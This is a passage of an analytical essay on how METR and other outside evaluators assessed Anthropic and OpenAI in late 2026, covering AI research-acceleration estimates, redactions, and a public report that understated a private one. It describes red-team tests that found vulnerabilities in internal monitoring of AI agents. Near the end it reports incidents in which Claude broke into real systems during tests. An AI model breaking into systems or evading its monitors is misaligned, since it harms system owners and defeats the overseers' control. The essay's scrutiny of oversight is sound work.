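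John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic, calling the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had asked for. The two views are compatible if METR concentrates on a few questions and says what it did not examine. METR promised to describe the scope, access and limitations of its work. Krell's test was whether Anthropic would give more evaluators access as its models became more capable.

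## October to December 2026: the first reports under the new terms

Between 20 October and 5 November 2026, METR published four documents about what evaluators had seen at Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers had agreed to all of this work before Anthropic announced its terms for embedded evaluators on 15 October. The documents are therefore better evidence of what developers accepted while still bargaining than of how the new terms work.

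### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the longest project, METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps build a better model, and that model helps build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and its public report was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) put the effort at about two and a half full-time people.

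The assessment had thus been under way for nine weeks when Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks and company hardware. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He said that the assessment had begun well before the embedded evaluators' work and was separate from it.

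Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas the October terms let it require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. Its November redactions therefore don't show how broadly it will interpret those categories.

METR called its access unprecedented. According to METR's list, which thezvi quoted, Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its methods had become, internal documents on research AI had done by itself, and figures on training compute, headcount, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Two Anthropic researchers often met METR's team and spent a lot of time collecting data for it, and METR believed they knew as much as anyone at the company about measuring the speed-up.

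The scope agreed beforehand for the interviews was wide but left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to share. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion. The answer would have been interesting because Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown during METR's review. METR did disclose that the check was dropped.

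### How METR measured the speed-up

METR relied mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. It compared how fast the number had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = growth rate since October 2025 ÷ growth rate before October 2025.

The result was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that either the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

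The estimate depended on models that had not been released to the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included data from newer models. As thezvi pointed out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in pace.

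METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, though some saw signs that it might soon make important contributions on its own.

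Anthropic's employees gave a much more dramatic account. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, they estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because people had answered with little thought and partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster to the same degree. A standard formula shows why. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the total speed-up is

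1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

With *s* = 12 and *f* = 0.55, the answer is about 2. A twelvefold gain on slightly more than half of the work would only double the overall pace if the rest were, say, waiting for training runs to finish. These shares are illustrative and don't come from METR.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and some disagreement remained within the team. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

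### From 100 pages to the public version

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on it.

METR used that right by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic considered even the full description of the data METR had seen too sensitive to publish, so METR published a summary. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the sensitive information.

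The effect was uneven. Readers can see how METR arrived at 1.9, what range other methods gave and why the figure might be wrong. They can check much less about the 80% because, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* noted, Anthropic had redacted most of the reasoning behind it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) Yet the share due to AI matters more for the future than the speed-up itself, because a speed-up from a burst of hiring would probably fade, while one caused by AI could lead to further speed-ups.

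METR criticised the effect of the redactions, writing that the report did not achieve transparency about the evidence and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than was ideal for such an important question. In the report's opening summary, METR did not judge whether Anthropic had been right to make the redactions, although it had done so for the small redactions in Anthropic's own reports in 2025 and March 2026.

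METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team also had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Publication rights can't solve this kind of problem, because developers recruit from the same small group of people who are able to evaluate them.

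### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. On the day of publication, McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

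The argument that disclosure would give rivals a roadmap is serious. Rivals could copy a training method, and people who fear a race between developers should not want that. The argument also has some force for the material on bottlenecks, since a competitor that learns data is not a constraint knows to spend its money elsewhere.

The argument for removing information has no obvious limit, because almost anything that explains why a company is moving fast could help another company do the same. A developer that sincerely cares about safety can therefore justify removing nearly all the evidence on this subject, and the more alarming the evidence is, the stronger the justification. Removing it also protects the developer's lead. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic was planning to list its shares on the stock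 market that same month.

thezvi wanted fewer redactions but would accept them if they were the price of getting the report. He endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the material. Legislators could then judge METR's reasoning without Anthropic having to show it to rivals, provided that they kept it confidential.

### "Not yet" in public, "plausible" in private

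The other document METR published on 5 November contains what may be the most useful finding of the exercise, which came from comparing two versions of the same text.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the point at which AI speeds up the company's work enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development. Its public *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, states that the speed-up was significant but had not reached a factor of two.

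Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

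A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public sentence was defensible. But it gave readers the wrong impression, because they could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold or that Anthropic had doubts. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could also have disclosed its doubts without revealing any method that a rival could copy.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, as Anthropic had argued, but that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. This supported METR's objection in May that the previous risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely (METR, 2026).

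Anthropic has a reasonable defence on the threshold itself. If only the contribution of AI counts, and the 80% applies to the increase in pace, a doubling gives

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8,

which is short of two. The uncertainty in both numbers is far larger than the gap, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic was right, but it does show how an honest analyst could come down on either side. METR's Ajeya Cotra, going by the report and Anthropic's policy, thought the company had already crossed the line.

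The argument resumed within days, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and judged that the model did not cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi replied that Anthropic could not say so with confidence after METR's findings. He acknowledged that METR's estimate was for Anthropic's use of Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3 and is weaker at AI research than the early version METR had been given. But he considered the models close enough for the objection to stand. To settle the question, an outsider would need the evidence that Anthropic had removed. McCandlish had promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy.

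### The lighter review of 20 October

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much narrower access for METR's other review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made minor changes but kept their conclusions. They expected future work to be done under different terms.

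They too accepted that the risk was low but questioned how Anthropic had reached that conclusion, according to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Reviewers in this position can find a bad inference or an unsupported assumption. But they are unlikely to notice if the report leaves out an inconvenient experiment, and a company loses little by letting them publish in full.

### OpenAI's monitoring pilot

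On 22 October METR published a broad summary of the summer's monitoring exercise, as OpenAI's terms allowed. The METR and Redwood researchers had found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents.

The summary described the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so its information was already three months old. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this. OpenAI's assurance would have been much more convincing if it had let the same two people return for a few days to test the repairs.

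METR had already run a very similar test at Anthropic. It lists a March 2026 report in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found new vulnerabilities. Both companies were willing to let an evaluator show that their systems were less solid than they might have looked from outside.

### The two companies compared

| | Anthropic, review of 20 October | Anthropic, assessment of 5 November | OpenAI, pilot of 22 October |
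|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Internal risk report only | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Three weeks testing the monitoring system on site |
| **Scope** | One section of a risk report | Speed of research, the part due to AI, and possible bottlenecks | Internal monitoring as it stood by 21 July |
| **Redaction** | Veto and redaction allowed, neither used | Any non-public information; most of the best evidence removed | Broad summary of a 61-page report, subject to redaction |
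| **Right to object** | METR disclosed the veto and that it went unused | METR could disclose redactions and whether findings depended on them | No independent right to disclose redactions |

Anthropic did better than OpenAI on the right to object. Unlike readers of OpenAI's summary, readers of the November assessment know roughly what is missing and how much it mattered. It is hard to rank the two companies on the amount removed, because Anthropic took out most of the best evidence on a very broad question, while OpenAI held back most of a report on a narrow one.

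The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because the pilot tested its defences, and details of defences are more dangerous to disclose than a growth rate. OpenAI had also given the Hugging Face investigators more freedom that summer, letting them quote some raw reasoning and tell readers about the important gaps. Each developer's terms varied so much between projects that knowing the company gives a reader little idea of how free an evaluator was.

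### Wide access with heavy redaction, or the reverse

Would the public learn more from an evaluator who sees almost everything and can publish little of it, or from one who sees little and publishes it all? One way to think about this is to ask how far a bare verdict should change a reader's mind. By the ordinary rule of probability,

odds after the verdict = odds before × (chance of this verdict if it is true ÷ chance of this verdict if it is false).

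An evaluator with wide access might reach the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. Its verdict would then multiply the odds in favor of its conclusion by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, even if it published no evidence. With narrow access, it might be right only 60% of the time, and its verdict would multiply the odds by just 1.5. Readers could learn more by checking the published reasoning, but this would not reveal a model that the evaluator never saw.

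Nobody knows the real percentages, but wide access seems to have made METR's verdict more informative. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A verdict deserves more weight when private evidence led people to a conclusion they had thought unlikely than when it confirmed what they already believed.

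METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to fit it together. Redaction does more damage when evidence is ambiguous, because that is when other experts would be most useful, and the redactions exclude them. If METR had seen a document that plainly answered the question, it could have passed on the answer and little would have been lost. A partial remedy would be to show the full report to a second evaluator or a government institute under the same confidentiality, and to publish whether it agreed.

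The discrepancy in the August report suggests a simpler remedy. METR needed the private version of a document that Anthropic had already written to find it, and Jurkovic and colleagues also had that version, but no wider access. A developer could let an evaluator compare the public and private versions of every risk report and say whether the public one is misleading. This would take days rather than months and would expose very few secrets. It could supplement deeper assessments but not replace them, because it would not have produced the estimate of 1.9, which required months of work with internal data.

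Giving an evaluator access can also help before the evaluator publishes anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. The company might have found the missing set even if it had not been preparing to share material with METR. METR's investigation of these incidents is separate from the November assessment, and METR's list of updates showed no report on them by late November.

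No report written entirely under Anthropic's October terms appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI's arrangements were even newer. Even if Transluce began its six-week assessment on the day OpenAI announced it, the assessment would last until the end of December, and Apollo's four months of work would run into March 2027.
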